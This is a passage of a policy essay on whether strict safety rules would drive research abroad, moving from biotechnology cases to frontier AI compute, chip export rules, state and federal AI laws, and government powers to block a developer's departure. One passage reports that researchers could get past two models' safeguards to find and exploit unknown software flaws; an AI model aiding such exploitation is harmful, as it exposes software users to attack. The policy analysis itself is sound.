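A scientist who emigrates takes a lot of expertise along but usually leaves behind the building, the equipment and most colleagues. L is often large for such a scientist, which fits Levine's finding that laboratory heads cared most about a strong network of collaborators. A company can pay for a move more easily, may already have a foreign site, and can move a project without moving the people who work on it. But its buildings may not sell for much, and its employees may prefer finding another job to moving abroad.

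Firms and their scientists can relocate independently of each other. The small number of stem cell scientists who emigrated is therefore weak evidence of what a company would do under a similar rule, and BASF's decision is weak evidence of whether individual plant scientists wanted to leave Germany.

### Strict rules in Cambridge, Massachusetts

An earlier dispute over recombinant DNA tests this account, because a city adopted unusually strict rules and the industry grew there anyway. Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. When the technique was new in the 1970s, some biologists feared it might create dangerous microbes. They discussed the risks at a conference at Asilomar, California, in 1975, and in June 1976 the NIH issued guidelines for the scientists it funded. The guidelines ranked laboratories by how securely they contained organisms,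 from P1 (least secure) to P4 (most secure).

That summer Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, a dense city that is also home to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler 2025) describes what followed. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings, and the city council imposed a three-month moratorium on all recombinant DNA work. The council also appointed a review board of residents, including clerical workers, physicians and a former mayor. The board treated its review as a kind of trial in which the research had to be proved safe "beyond all reasonable doubt." It wrote in its January 1977 report that the possible departure of researchers "was never an issue in the deliberations."

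The board recommended allowing most of the work under conditions. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant Molecule Technology* went beyond the NIH guidelines by banning P4 research and creating a city committee to oversee the universities' own safety committees. The city's health commissioner believed that no other place in the world had such prohibitions.

This activity rule covered a single city, so s was 0, and a laboratory could escape it by moving a few miles. Some scientists went elsewhere at first. Harvard biologists borrowed laboratory space at MIT, in New York and further away until their own facility was ready. The Harvard chemist Walter Gilbert feared delays under the Cambridge rules and took important gene-cloning experiments to Porton Down, a British biological warfare laboratory. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained that the city forbade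 work that the NIH allowed.

Companies could have avoided Cambridge, as companies in California avoided places where they expected restrictions. Genentech chose industrial South San Francisco partly because it feared public demands for regulation elsewhere. Cetus, based in Berkeley, put its recombinant DNA laboratories in neighbouring Emeryville.

Biogen, which Gilbert had helped found, was looking for an American site in 1980. One of its investors warned about the Cambridge committee and suggested nearby cities, but Biogen's American scientific advisers insisted on being close to Harvard or MIT. The company found no suitable site in Somerville, and officials in Malden were uneasy about the work. An executive wrote that the battle had already been fought in Cambridge, while the surrounding towns were uncertain.

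Biogen helped restore the rules. Its inquiry revealed that the city had accidentally repealed the 1977 ordinance in 1978. The company negotiated a new one that also covered large-scale production, and accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees. It refused only an annual review of its permit, because the city could then have closed an expensive plant at any time. The council agreed to annual inspections instead and passed the ordinance eight to one in April 1981. The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA* reported that companies would have to share the cost of enforcement.

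The Genetics Institute, another company with Harvard founders, instead chose a building in Somerville, which had no recombinant DNA rules. About 200 residents came to a meeting in early 1981, the city refused a permit and began to consider a ban, and the company gave up on the site. It then went to Boston, which had no rules either, and its arrival prompted the city to write some. The company settled in Cambridge in 1982.

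These episodes show that the four-cost comparison leaves out the rules a mover will face at the destination. A town without rules may adopt them as soon as a laboratory arrives, so L should include the expected cost of future rules there. Suppose, with invented numbers, that compliance in Cambridge costs a company $200,000 a year. The next town has no rules, but each year it has a one-in-ten chance of shutting down the company's $5 million laboratory. The expected loss is $500,000 a year, so the company is better off in Cambridge, despite its stricter rules.

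### Whether clear rules attract investment

Scheffler argues that the Cambridge rules helped the industry because they were predictable. Laboratories could cost four times as much as ordinary offices and were hard to convert to other uses. Venture investors wanted their money to pay for scientists, so companies borrowed from banks to build their laboratories. Banks worried that public opposition might stop a project halfway, and lenders and landlords asked the city committee for proof that it had approved a company.

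Later the state's biotechnology trade group promoted a model ordinance that closely resembled the one in Cambridge. By 2024 ninety communities in the Boston area had adopted their own rules. Companies valued a settled procedure, but they did not welcome every rule. In a 1990 survey, two-thirds were concerned that local regulation would be an obstacle.

Some accounts give the rules much of the credit for Cambridge's biotechnology industry. Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI* says that the policies of 1976 helped make the city a global biotechnology capital. But Cambridge also had many other advantages. Umemura (2025), in *Translating Emergent Technologies into Novel Therapeutics*, points to its universities, skilled workers, and community of venture capitalists and lawyers. The city also had plenty of empty land near MIT, because it had cleared 29 acres for a NASA research centre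 that the agency gave up in 1970. Umemura concludes that the local restrictions delayed the industry in the short term but supported its growth in the long term.

These companies probably wanted to be in the area because of its universities. But the Genetics Institute's sites in Somerville and Boston were also close to Harvard laboratories, so proximity does not explain why the company ended up in Cambridge. The difference was that Cambridge had settled its biotechnology rules. The company's chief executive also wanted to leave Boston because the site there had no room for manufacturing.

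Cambridge's predictable rules were attractive only because the neighbouring towns were unpredictable. Genentech chose South San Francisco, which offered a site without a local fight. Scheffler concedes, in MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom*, that the idea that regulation anchors business has little support in economic theory. The Cambridge case supports the narrower claim that a company may prefer a known burden to an unknown one when the public is already alarmed.

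The text of the rule may also have mattered less than how the city adopted it. Lowe and Feldman (2008) report in *Constructing entrepreneurial advantage* that Berkeley passed an ordinance identical to Cambridge's, but scientists and entrepreneurs came to see the two in opposite ways. They attribute this to differences in how the cities involved and educated their citizens. Like Cambridge, Berkeley had a leading research university, which makes the comparison more useful than most. With only two cities, though, many other differences could be responsible.

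### What two famous cases can prove

People cite Pedersen and BASF because they left. A strict rule that nobody fled gets no news coverage, so it rarely comes up when people look for precedents. Historians, by contrast, study Cambridge because a large industry grew there. A city that adopted a similar ordinance but never attracted a laboratory would be much less well known.

Cases chosen in this way cannot show how often strict rules drive research away. Two departures would be alarming if there had been four strict rules, but not if there had been two hundred. To estimate the rate, someone would have to list every restrictive biotechnology rule of the period, including the forgotten ones, and find out what researchers did under each.

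Pedersen's move alone refutes the claim that restrictions never drive out a leading scientist. The two cases also count against the idea that strict rules usually empty a field. Neither was a wholesale departure, even though these examples would tend to exaggerate relocation if people remember them because they looked like departures.

O'Brien-Udry and Pratt describe less famous examples. South Korea tightened its rules on cloning research after a 2005 scandal over fabricated results, and South Korean scientists moved their laboratories to the United States, China, Qatar and elsewhere. Scientists based in the United States took embryo research to clinics in Mexico and Ukraine to avoid breaking federal law.

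O'Brien-Udry and Pratt's main evidence avoids much of the selection problem because it does not start from scientists known to have left. They traced more than 100,000 scientists who had published on genetic engineering, much as the MEDLINE analysis traced stem cell scientists, and scored 39 countries by how strictly each regulated gene editing. They then tested whether scientists became more likely to choose permissive countries after 2012, when CRISPR appeared and made gene editing much more rewarding.

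Gene-editing researchers did move toward countries with more permissive rules, but the effect was small. For each point by which the destination's rules were stricter than those of the country of origin, about 0.03 fewer researchers a year moved between an average pair of countries. Strictness scores ran from −2.1 to 3.3. On this estimate, Germany, one of the strictest countries, lost about 31 gene-editing researchers between 2012 and 2019, or roughly four a year. Scientists in an unrelated field showed no such shift, which suggests that permissive countries were not just becoming more attractive to all scientists.

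The size of the effect is uncertain, since the 2022 version put it at about 0.2 researchers a year, roughly six times as large. The scores mostly reflect rules on human embryos, inherited genetic changes and gene therapy, while the sample includes anyone who published on genetic engineering. The rules hardly affected many of these people's work, so the average could hide a larger effect on those whose work they restricted. Countries with strict rules also had fewer gene-therapy trials and patent applications after 2012 than expected from their earlier record, so a country can lose commercial development even if few of its scientists emigrate.

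### Public backlash crosses borders

The Genetics Institute met public fear of recombinant DNA in one Massachusetts city after another. O'Brien-Udry and Pratt tested whether a scandal in one country can similarly affect public opinion in another. In July 2020 they surveyed 1,075 Americans, some of whom first read an invented news story, set in the United States, Britain or China, about scientists who had altered the genes of babies. Everyone then rated four statements about American gene editing from 0 to 10.

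A scandal in the United States lowered support for public funding, support for patients' access to gene therapies, and trust in American scientists by about half a point each. A scandal in China also lowered all three. A scandal in Britain lowered support for funding, but it had a weaker effect on support for access and none on trust. Overall, the effects of the foreign scandals were not measurably different from those of the domestic one.

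If risky work moves from a country with strict rules to a laxer one, an accident there may still hurt the country it left, because the public in that country may turn against the whole field. The researchers who moved can also lose funders and customers in other countries after such an accident, which adds to L.

None of the scandals increased demand for stricter regulation. O'Brien-Udry and Pratt suggest that demand had little room to rise, because even people who had read no story already wanted strict rules. The survey measured opinions immediately after people read a short article, so it cannot show how long a real backlash would last or whether governments would act on it.

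## Whether frontier AI development could move in the same way

Some parts of frontier AI development are as easy to move as a stem cell line, and others are harder to move than BASF's greenhouses. A developer's main product is a set of model weights, which anyone with access can copy over a network. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which would fit on an ordinary hard drive. The researchers who trained the model can move abroad, as Pedersen did, but without compute they can do little research and make little use of the weights.

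### Compute and electricity

The leading AI supercomputer in March 2025 was Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI had built in Memphis, Tennessee. It used 200,000 chips, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an analysis of 500 such systems. The hardware cost $7 billion and needed 300 megawatts of power, as much as 250,000 households. The hardware costs and power needs of leading systems were doubling every year. At that pace, the leading system at the end of 2026 would contain about $24 billion of hardware and need about 1,000 megawatts.

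A developer could fly the chips abroad, but it would need a building there with enough electricity to run them. It might not have to buy the chips, since most frontier developers do not own the ones they use, according to *AI Chip Owners* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources going into AI. A developer that rents its chips can leave without selling anything, but it still has to find a provider abroad with enough capacity to replace what it gives up.

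Most AI computing capacity is in the United States. Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, so customs records show fairly well where they go next. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the American share of the AI compute added since 2022 at 72 percent and the Chinese share at about 10 percent, including Chinese-made chips. The American share rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same estimates.

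That leaves about 18 percent for all other countries combined. Very large sites are similarly concentrated. In *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, Liang (2026) counts more than 60 that were in operation or under construction in July 2026, only three of them in China.

Developers are also building elsewhere. In May 2025, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 announced a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, and two months later OpenAI announced a 230-megawatt site in northern Norway. In October, Google said it would spend $15 billion over five years on an AI centre in Visakhapatnam, India. These are announced sizes, and such sites usually open in stages. The Abu Dhabi cluster would have enough power for one leading system of 2026, but if power needs keep doubling, it will soon be too small for newer ones. War is another risk in the Gulf. Epoch AI warned in April 2026 that a long crisis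 in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

A developer that wanted to leave might outbid other customers for existing capacity abroad. According to Epoch AI, much of the world's AI compute goes to users other than frontier developers, although OpenAI and Anthropic are taking a growing share. But it also estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a developer that left the United States might still rent from an American company.

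### Chinese developers who trained abroad

Chinese companies have already moved AI work abroad because of a rule. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted the sale of its most powerful AI chips to China. According to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, a Chinese company could legally rent the same chips in a third country for most of that time, because the US government had held for nearly twenty years that providing cloud computing is not an export.

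Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, trained their latest language models in Southeast Asia, according to The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). The practice grew after April 2025, when the Trump administration moved to restrict sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia made specifically for China. Companies typically leased space in data centres that non-Chinese firms owned and ran.

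Smaller companies did the same. INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's leading Blackwell chips through a data centre in Indonesia, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026). In early 2025, four engineers from a Chinese company flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives. They reportedly rented about 300 Nvidia servers there to process the data, apparently without breaking any law (Asia Times).

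Much of the work stayed in China. Chinese rules forbid companies to send private data out of the country, so developers had to adapt models to local clients' data at home. Companies increasingly ran their finished models on Chinese chips. DeepSeek, a developer in Hangzhou, trained at home because it had bought a large stock of Nvidia chips before the controls took effect. The companies that trained abroad moved only that stage of the work and kept their headquarters and most of their business in China, much as European seed companies could plant their field trials in America.

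The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in October 2026 that chips in foreign data centres could supply about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027 (Chan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*).

The United States closed this route the following month with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips if they know that a data centre in any country will use them to provide "significant" compute to a company that has its headquarters in China or a Chinese parent. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of processing performance, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. INF Tech's 2,300 newer chips would far exceed it. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which issued the rule, said it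 wanted to stop companies from using third countries to get round its limits on chip exports (BIS, 2026).

The effects appeared within weeks. Z.AI fell behind schedule on its next flagship model, and Moonshot AI warned that each of its main releases could take more than a year instead of six months. AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) reports that Tencent was considering moving up to half its Nvidia chip budget to Chinese suppliers, who cannot make enough to meet demand. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) says that data centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips and that banks had put loans on hold.

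This history supports part of what OpenAI said about Britain. A developer can move a training run quickly and without moving many people, so a safety rule that applied only to training inside one country could lose much of its effect. But the Chinese companies went abroad to get chips they could not buy at home, whereas an American developer escaping a safety rule would be leaving the country that has most of those chips. Switching data centers also stopped helping the Chinese companies once the United States applied its rule to the company instead of the data center.

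### Laws that follow the model or the company

The EU AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, even if it has no office there. If training used more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk," and the developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These duties are the same whether the company trains the model in Texas, Abu Dhabi or Paris. The Act's preamble takes the same approach to copyright, a kind of extension that OpenAI opposed in Britain.

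A developer that trained a powerful model and kept it in-house would mostly fall outside the Act. The Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, and its preamble generally excludes models that a company uses only for its own internal processes.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year counts as large and must also publish a safety framework. Neither definition depends on where the company has its headquarters or data centres.

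New York's RAISE Act is more explicit about territory. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53 and adopted the same revenue threshold.

Under either law, a developer that moved from San Francisco to Austin would gain little unless it also gave up its customers in the state that passed the law. Scott Wiener made the same point about SB 1047 in 2024, when he said OpenAI's warning made no sense because the bill covered companies doing business in California, wherever they were headquartered.

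A developer could escape a law that regulates only training by training abroad and selling the model to the same customers. In the four-cost comparison, s, the share of the burden that follows a developer who moves, would be 0 under such a law and close to 1 under a rule on release.

The proposals before Congress in December 2026 contain both kinds of rule. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of these proposals, each of which would create a Commerce Department regulator with power to block dangerous models.

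| Proposal | Main requirement | Kind of rule | Gain from training abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Approval before an advanced model's release | Market-access rule, if it covers foreign models too | Little, unless the developer gives up American users |
| SAFE AI Act | Government tests before release or internal use, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Market-access rule for release, activity rule for the rest | Possibly large for internal work |
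| FRONTIER Act | Independent evaluations, with no binding federal safety standards | Depends on what triggers an evaluation | Little, because the burden is light |

The last two columns apply this distinction and do not come from Hashim and colleagues. The incentive to relocate depends heavily on how a law is drafted. If Congress required approval only for models developed in the United States, a foreign rival could sell to Americans without approval, and an American developer would have a good reason to move its development abroad.

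The SAFE AI Act gives developers the clearest reason to move. Its regulator could limit the growth of a model's capabilities or the resources used to develop it, and could in effect ban fully automated AI research. A company that did such research abroad and used the results only there would not be releasing anything in the United States. To cover that company, Congress would have to apply the limits to the company itself and its affiliates, as the November chip rule does with Chinese firms.

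The MONITOR Act might change less than it seems to. Hashim and colleagues describe it as in effect formalising the Trump administration's existing approach. If so, American developers already work under something like approval before release.

Market-access rules reduce arbitrage, but if many countries adopt them, a company may face different requirements in each market. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, describes this as a trade-off between arbitrage and fragmentation, and expects governments to have trouble agreeing on common rules.

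### What companies did after threatening to leave

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act but would stop operating in the EU if it could not. Two days later he wrote that the company had no plans to leave. OpenAI announced an office in Dublin that September, and in the summer of 2025 it signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models.

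Altman's remark was closer to a threat to withdraw from the EU market than a warning about relocation, though it is often grouped with such warnings. OpenAI had little research in the EU to move. OpenAI stayed, but this does not prove that he was bluffing, because he was objecting to a draft. OpenAI had lobbied against treating general-purpose models as "high-risk," and the final law gave them a separate category with lighter duties. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI was openly calling for licences for powerful models at about the time of Altman's remark.

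Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, so the warning that engineers would leave went untested. The bill would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and made developers liable for some of the harm they caused. *Innovation Can't Win*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, called the veto a narrow escape for California's AI companies and laboratories.

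SB 53 did become law, but it requires much less than SB 1047 would have. In September 2026 Newsom set up a working group to suggest how to strengthen the state's AI safety laws. Anthropic responded on 15 October that California should be able to ask a court to block a model that posed a serious risk. Such an order could stop the model's release, its use inside the company or further work on it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models*). OpenAI replied five days later, supporting shutdown controls and safety auditors inside companies but not court orders.

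Two years after telling Wiener that his bill would drive people out of California, OpenAI was helping the state write a stronger one. That is some evidence against taking the earlier warning literally. It is weaker evidence about how companies would respond to strict rules, because SB 53 mainly requires them to publish and report information, and few companies would move to avoid that.

The companies have mostly tried to change the rules instead of moving to escape them. Anthropic, for example, circulated its own federal bill to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even have made it harder for the government to stop a dangerous release. Lobbying costs less than moving, and often includes a warning about relocation. A frontier developer also has a real chance of influencing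 the law that would govern it, whereas Pedersen could not have rewritten federal stem cell policy.

### Products withheld from Europe

Companies have followed through on warnings that they would withhold or delay products more often than on warnings that they would leave. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU a version of its Llama model that could interpret images, though it still offered text-only versions there. Apple delayed a set of AI features in the EU and released them on iPhones there the following spring. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold cite both companies as evidence that the EU may find it hard to set standards for the rest of the world. They note that Google and Meta had earlier pulled out of China rather than comply with its censorship laws.

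Meta's difficulty was largely with European privacy law, and Apple blamed a competition law that requires it to let other companies' products work with its own. The AI Act was not the main obstacle in either European case, so reports that a strict safety law kept these products out of Europe are misleading. However, the companies may also have been unsure how the new Act would apply.

BASF's decision about its potatoes was also a market withdrawal, and all three companies continued their research. But BASF was developing Amflora and Fortuna for European fields, so it stopped developing them when it gave up on Europe. Meta and Apple had made their products for the whole world. Leaving out the EU lost them some customers and saved them some legal work, but development went on as before. They could also reverse the decision with a software update, whereas BASF would have needed years to restart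 a breeding programme.

Such a delay mainly hurts the people who wanted the product. Few European farmers had asked for the potatoes that Europe lost, but Apple's European customers had to wait for features on phones they had already bought. Voters may notice missing phone features sooner than missing potatoes, which gives a company that withholds a product some influence over the rules, although withholding it does not move any laboratories.

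### What moving would cost a frontier developer

SB 53 costs developers little by the standards of the industry, and its maximum fine is $1 million per violation. If a developer had to buy a leading computing system abroad for $24 billion and used it for four years, the hardware alone would cost $6 billion a year. Spending that much to avoid a reporting duty would make no financial sense.

An approval rule would burden developers more, mostly by delaying them. A developer might lawfully avoid it by training a model just below the threshold, but a company that competes to have the best model could not do this for long, because giving up frontier models would mean giving up most of its business. Such a company would therefore have to choose between complying and moving, and comparing the delay each would cause is a convenient way to weigh them.

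Baidu reportedly waited six months for Chinese regulators, and Moonshot expects to lose six months or more on each major release without its foreign compute. Moonshot's figure is the company's own warning, and another developer might find replacements faster. The table uses both figures in its first row and Moonshot's in the next two. The other numbers are invented.

| Case, in months per release | Review (B) | Share that follows the mover (s) | Saved by moving | Lost by moving (M + L) | Cheaper |
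|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release, American users kept | 6 | 1 | 0 | 6 | Stay |
| Approval before training, quick regulator | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | Stay |
| Approval before training, slow regulator | 12 | 0 | 12 | 6 | Move |
| New data centre that could go in either country | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | Build abroad |

If moving delays a developer by six months but avoids the review entirely, it saves time only when the review would take longer than six months. If 80 percent of the review burden still applies abroad, moving avoids only a fifth of it, so the review would have to take more than 30 months. A regulator can make relocation less attractive by reviewing models faster or by covering those developed abroad.

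The comparison assumes that the developer could move if it were willing to pay. It also leaves out the possible loss of investors and partners, which would raise L.

The traits that made biotechnology mobile give a mixed picture for AI.

| Trait | Stem cell research, 2001 | BASF's plant biotechnology, 2012 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap and portable equipment | Yes | Partly | Weights yes, compute and power no |
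| A few key people | Yes | Partly | Partly: a small team can leave, but large companies do the work |
| Site open elsewhere | For some | Yes | For single training runs, but hardly for a whole company |
| Customers outside the territory | Does not apply | Yes, mainly in the Americas | Yes, but American customers are hard to give up |
| No substitute at home | Only at poorer universities | Yes | Yes, if the rule covers all frontier training |
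| Rule stops at the border | Yes | For trials, not for sales | For rules on training, not for rules on release |

BASF already had a site near its best customers, while an American AI developer would be moving away from its chips and many of its customers. A developer in Britain or Germany is in nearly the opposite position. Most of the compute is abroad, the home market is smaller, and the United States is an obvious place to go. Lancieri and colleagues suggest that the Trump administration's lighter approach of 2025 may have encouraged companies to shift operations to the United States.

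The last trait in the table matters most because lawmakers can decide whether a rule covers models from abroad. They have little control over the weight of a data centre or the number of engineers needed to run one.

### New projects and smaller developers

The discussion above covers companies deciding whether to move existing operations. A country could lose much of the industry even if none of them left, because new projects have no moving costs. A developer still choosing a site for its next data centre can pick another country over a small difference in rules, as in the last row of the table of delays.

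AI compute is growing fast enough to make this a serious objection. The world total has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). At that rate, about 70 percent of the compute that will exist in one year, and about 91 percent of what will exist in two, is not yet in use. If new chips went elsewhere, the United States could keep every chip it has today and still hold a small share of the total by 2029.

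Investment in China has responded in this way. On 19 November 2026, the day the chip rule took effect, Alibaba's chief executive said the company might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data centre capacity. Tencent expected to spend less in 2027 than in 2026. Neither company is leaving China, but both may build less. Those cuts followed a loss of chips, though, whereas a safety rule would not limit how many chips developers could buy.

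Smaller developers are also less tied to one place. A start-up that needs a few hundred servers can find them in Malaysia, as the engineers with the suitcases did. These companies have little reason to move under current laws, because the heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The Great American AI Act, a federal draft from June 2026, used the same threshold, according to ArcaMax. A start-up that expects to pass that threshold might still put its main office in a country without such duties.

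So far the data point the other way for the United States, whose share of new compute was higher in the first half of 2026 than its average since 2022. But no strict federal safety law was in force then, so the figures cannot show how investors would respond to one. If Congress passes an approval rule, several observations would help show whether work is shifting at the margin:

- The American share of new AI chips, which Epoch AI estimates from customs records, would fall after the law passed or once it looked certain to pass.
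- Developers would announce more training sites abroad, as opposed to sites that only run finished models for local users.
- Researchers who leave American developers to start companies would found more of them in other countries.
- An unusual number of companies would stop just short of the law's compute or revenue threshold.

A fall in the American share would not by itself show that the law had driven development abroad, because a shortage of electricity could have the same effect, as Anthropic has warned. Power shortages affect every company that builds data centres, whereas the law would affect only those that train models above its threshold. If frontier developers and other companies moved their new sites abroad at the same rate, electricity would be the more likely cause. If frontier developers moved theirs much faster, the law probably contributed.

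## Whether a government could stop a frontier AI company from leaving

Nobody seems to have tried to stop Pedersen or BASF from leaving. Accounts of the two moves mention regret and recruitment, but not a government withholding permission. The governments had little reason to withhold it. The Bush administration objected to destroying embryos, and several European governments did not want GM crops grown in their countries, so they could accept losing some of this research.

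A government that imposes a safety rule on frontier AI usually wants both the technology and oversight of it, and it loses both if the developer leaves. Frontier AI also has military uses. The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan called keeping America's dominance in AI a "national security imperative."

### Powers over chips, weights and money

A company would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property abroad to escape American control. Redwood Research argues that existing law lets the president block most of this without asking Congress, and that anyone who defied the president could go to prison.

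The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which cover chips. Sending a controlled chip out of the country counts as an export even if the owner never sells it, so BIS can require a licence from a company moving its own hardware.

Whether BIS now requires a licence to export advanced chips depends on the destination. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which, according to the law firm Perkins Coie, extended the licence requirement to every destination, with exemptions for close allies. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, and BIS stopped enforcing it. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) notes that older requirements still apply, including for exports to companies with headquarters in China. A developer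 could probably ship its chips to Norway without a licence unless BIS introduced a new requirement.

According to GAO, the audit office of Congress, the AI Diffusion Rule also required licences to export the weights of the most advanced models. BIS stopped enforcing the rule but never formally repealed it, so Pillsbury, another law firm, warned exporters that it "remains codified and legally in effect." BIS planned to repeal it by the end of September 2026. Redwood Research therefore somewhat overstates the present law when it writes that moving a company's intellectual property would be illegal. But the government could make such a move illegal at short notice, which may be enough for Redwood's argument.

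The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president block dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest when there is an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. A company moving to Toronto would have to lease offices, open bank accounts and transfer patents to a Canadian subsidiary, and most of these dealings would involve a foreign interest.

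In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the leading recent decision on the act, the U.S. Supreme Court held in February 2026 that IEEPA does not authorise the president to impose tariffs, because the Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress and the act never mentions tariffs or duties. But the act does expressly allow a president to block, prevent or prohibit transactions, as the Court observed, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. Freezing a company's transfers abroad fits those words much better than a tariff does, a distinction Redwood Research also draws.

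The requirement of a foreign threat looks more vulnerable to challenge. If an American company left for Canada to avoid an American safety law, its lawyers would question whether there was a threat from abroad. Redwood Research replies that this requirement has been interpreted broadly in presidents' favor, and that powerful AI outside American control would probably satisfy it. That may be right, but no court has considered such a case.

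Neither power keeps employees in the country, but Redwood Research thinks they could not secretly take the company with them. Smugglers usually move chips in batches of a few thousand, while a frontier developer would have to move millions, along with hundreds or thousands of staff. Any bank, shipping company or cloud provider that helped after the government forbade the move would also be breaking the law. Employees might copy the weights, but they would be exposed if a very capable model appeared abroad without a long training run.

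### The restrictions on Anthropic in June 2026

The least certain step is whether a president would use these powers against an American company. In June 2026 the Trump administration came close to using them against Anthropic, although the company was not trying to leave.

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could access its Mythos and Fable models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another American company had reportedly told senior officials that researchers could get past the models' safeguards and use them to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic called the problem narrow. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

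Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes this as the first known American use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier model on national security grounds. The letter also covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted those employees and a group of trusted partners from the restriction on Mythos 5. Four days later he withdrew all the controls, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

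The government can evidently act fast. The Commerce Department often sends companies private "is-informed" letters like this one, usually to stop sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls this letter's breadth unprecedented. The head of BIS told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026). The department could send such a letter the same day a company started to pack its chips.

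The letter's legality is less clear. Mayer Brown points out that the letter departed from BIS's long-standing view that using software remotely is not an export unless technology or source code is transferred. A bill to extend BIS's powers to remote access was also before Congress, which suggests that legislators thought BIS lacked those powers. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter, but Lutnick withdrew it after 18 days, so the courts may never rule on it.

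Much of this doubt would not arise if a developer relocated. Sending weights to a foreign data centre transfers the technology itself, so BIS would not have to argue that access alone is an export. BIS would still have to show that the weights were a controlled item, which would be easier if it kept or replaced the 2025 rule.

A restriction like the one in the letter would also apply to a company that had already left. If Anthropic had been in Toronto and still subject to such a letter, its Canadian engineers would have needed American permission to work on their own model. Anthropic could have ignored the letter, but only by risking its access to American chips, customers and banks.

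### Ways round a ban

#### Growing abroad gradually

A developer might avoid a confrontation by putting each new data centre abroad until little of its work remained in the United States. Redwood Research expects the government to resist this too, and cites a Biden-era requirement, since dropped, that companies keep at least half of their compute in the country.

The AI Action Plan, however, calls on the United States to export its "full AI technology stack" to allies, and Miller & Chevalier reports that BIS gave the United Arab Emirates more favourable treatment in July 2026. An American developer that builds in Abu Dhabi is therefore acting in line with US policy, at least while the company remains American.

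A developer that trains its models abroad but keeps its executives, investors and bank accounts in the United States is still subject to American law. But it can avoid a rule on training if it has a large data centre abroad and permission to send chips there, which the government has been willing to give. Redwood Research's argument is strong when applied to a complete departure but much weaker when applied to this kind of partial one.

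#### Leaving to start a new company

Researchers can also resign and found a company abroad, and a government that lets them join foreign developers such as Mistral could hardly object. If half of a developer's research staff left together for the same city, officials would probably treat the departures as an attempt to move the company, and could deny the new firm chips.

The founders would start without weights and would have to raise money and find compute, so they would at first lose most of their former employer's lead. How long they took to catch up would depend on how much of that lead was know-how they remembered.

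#### Friendly governments

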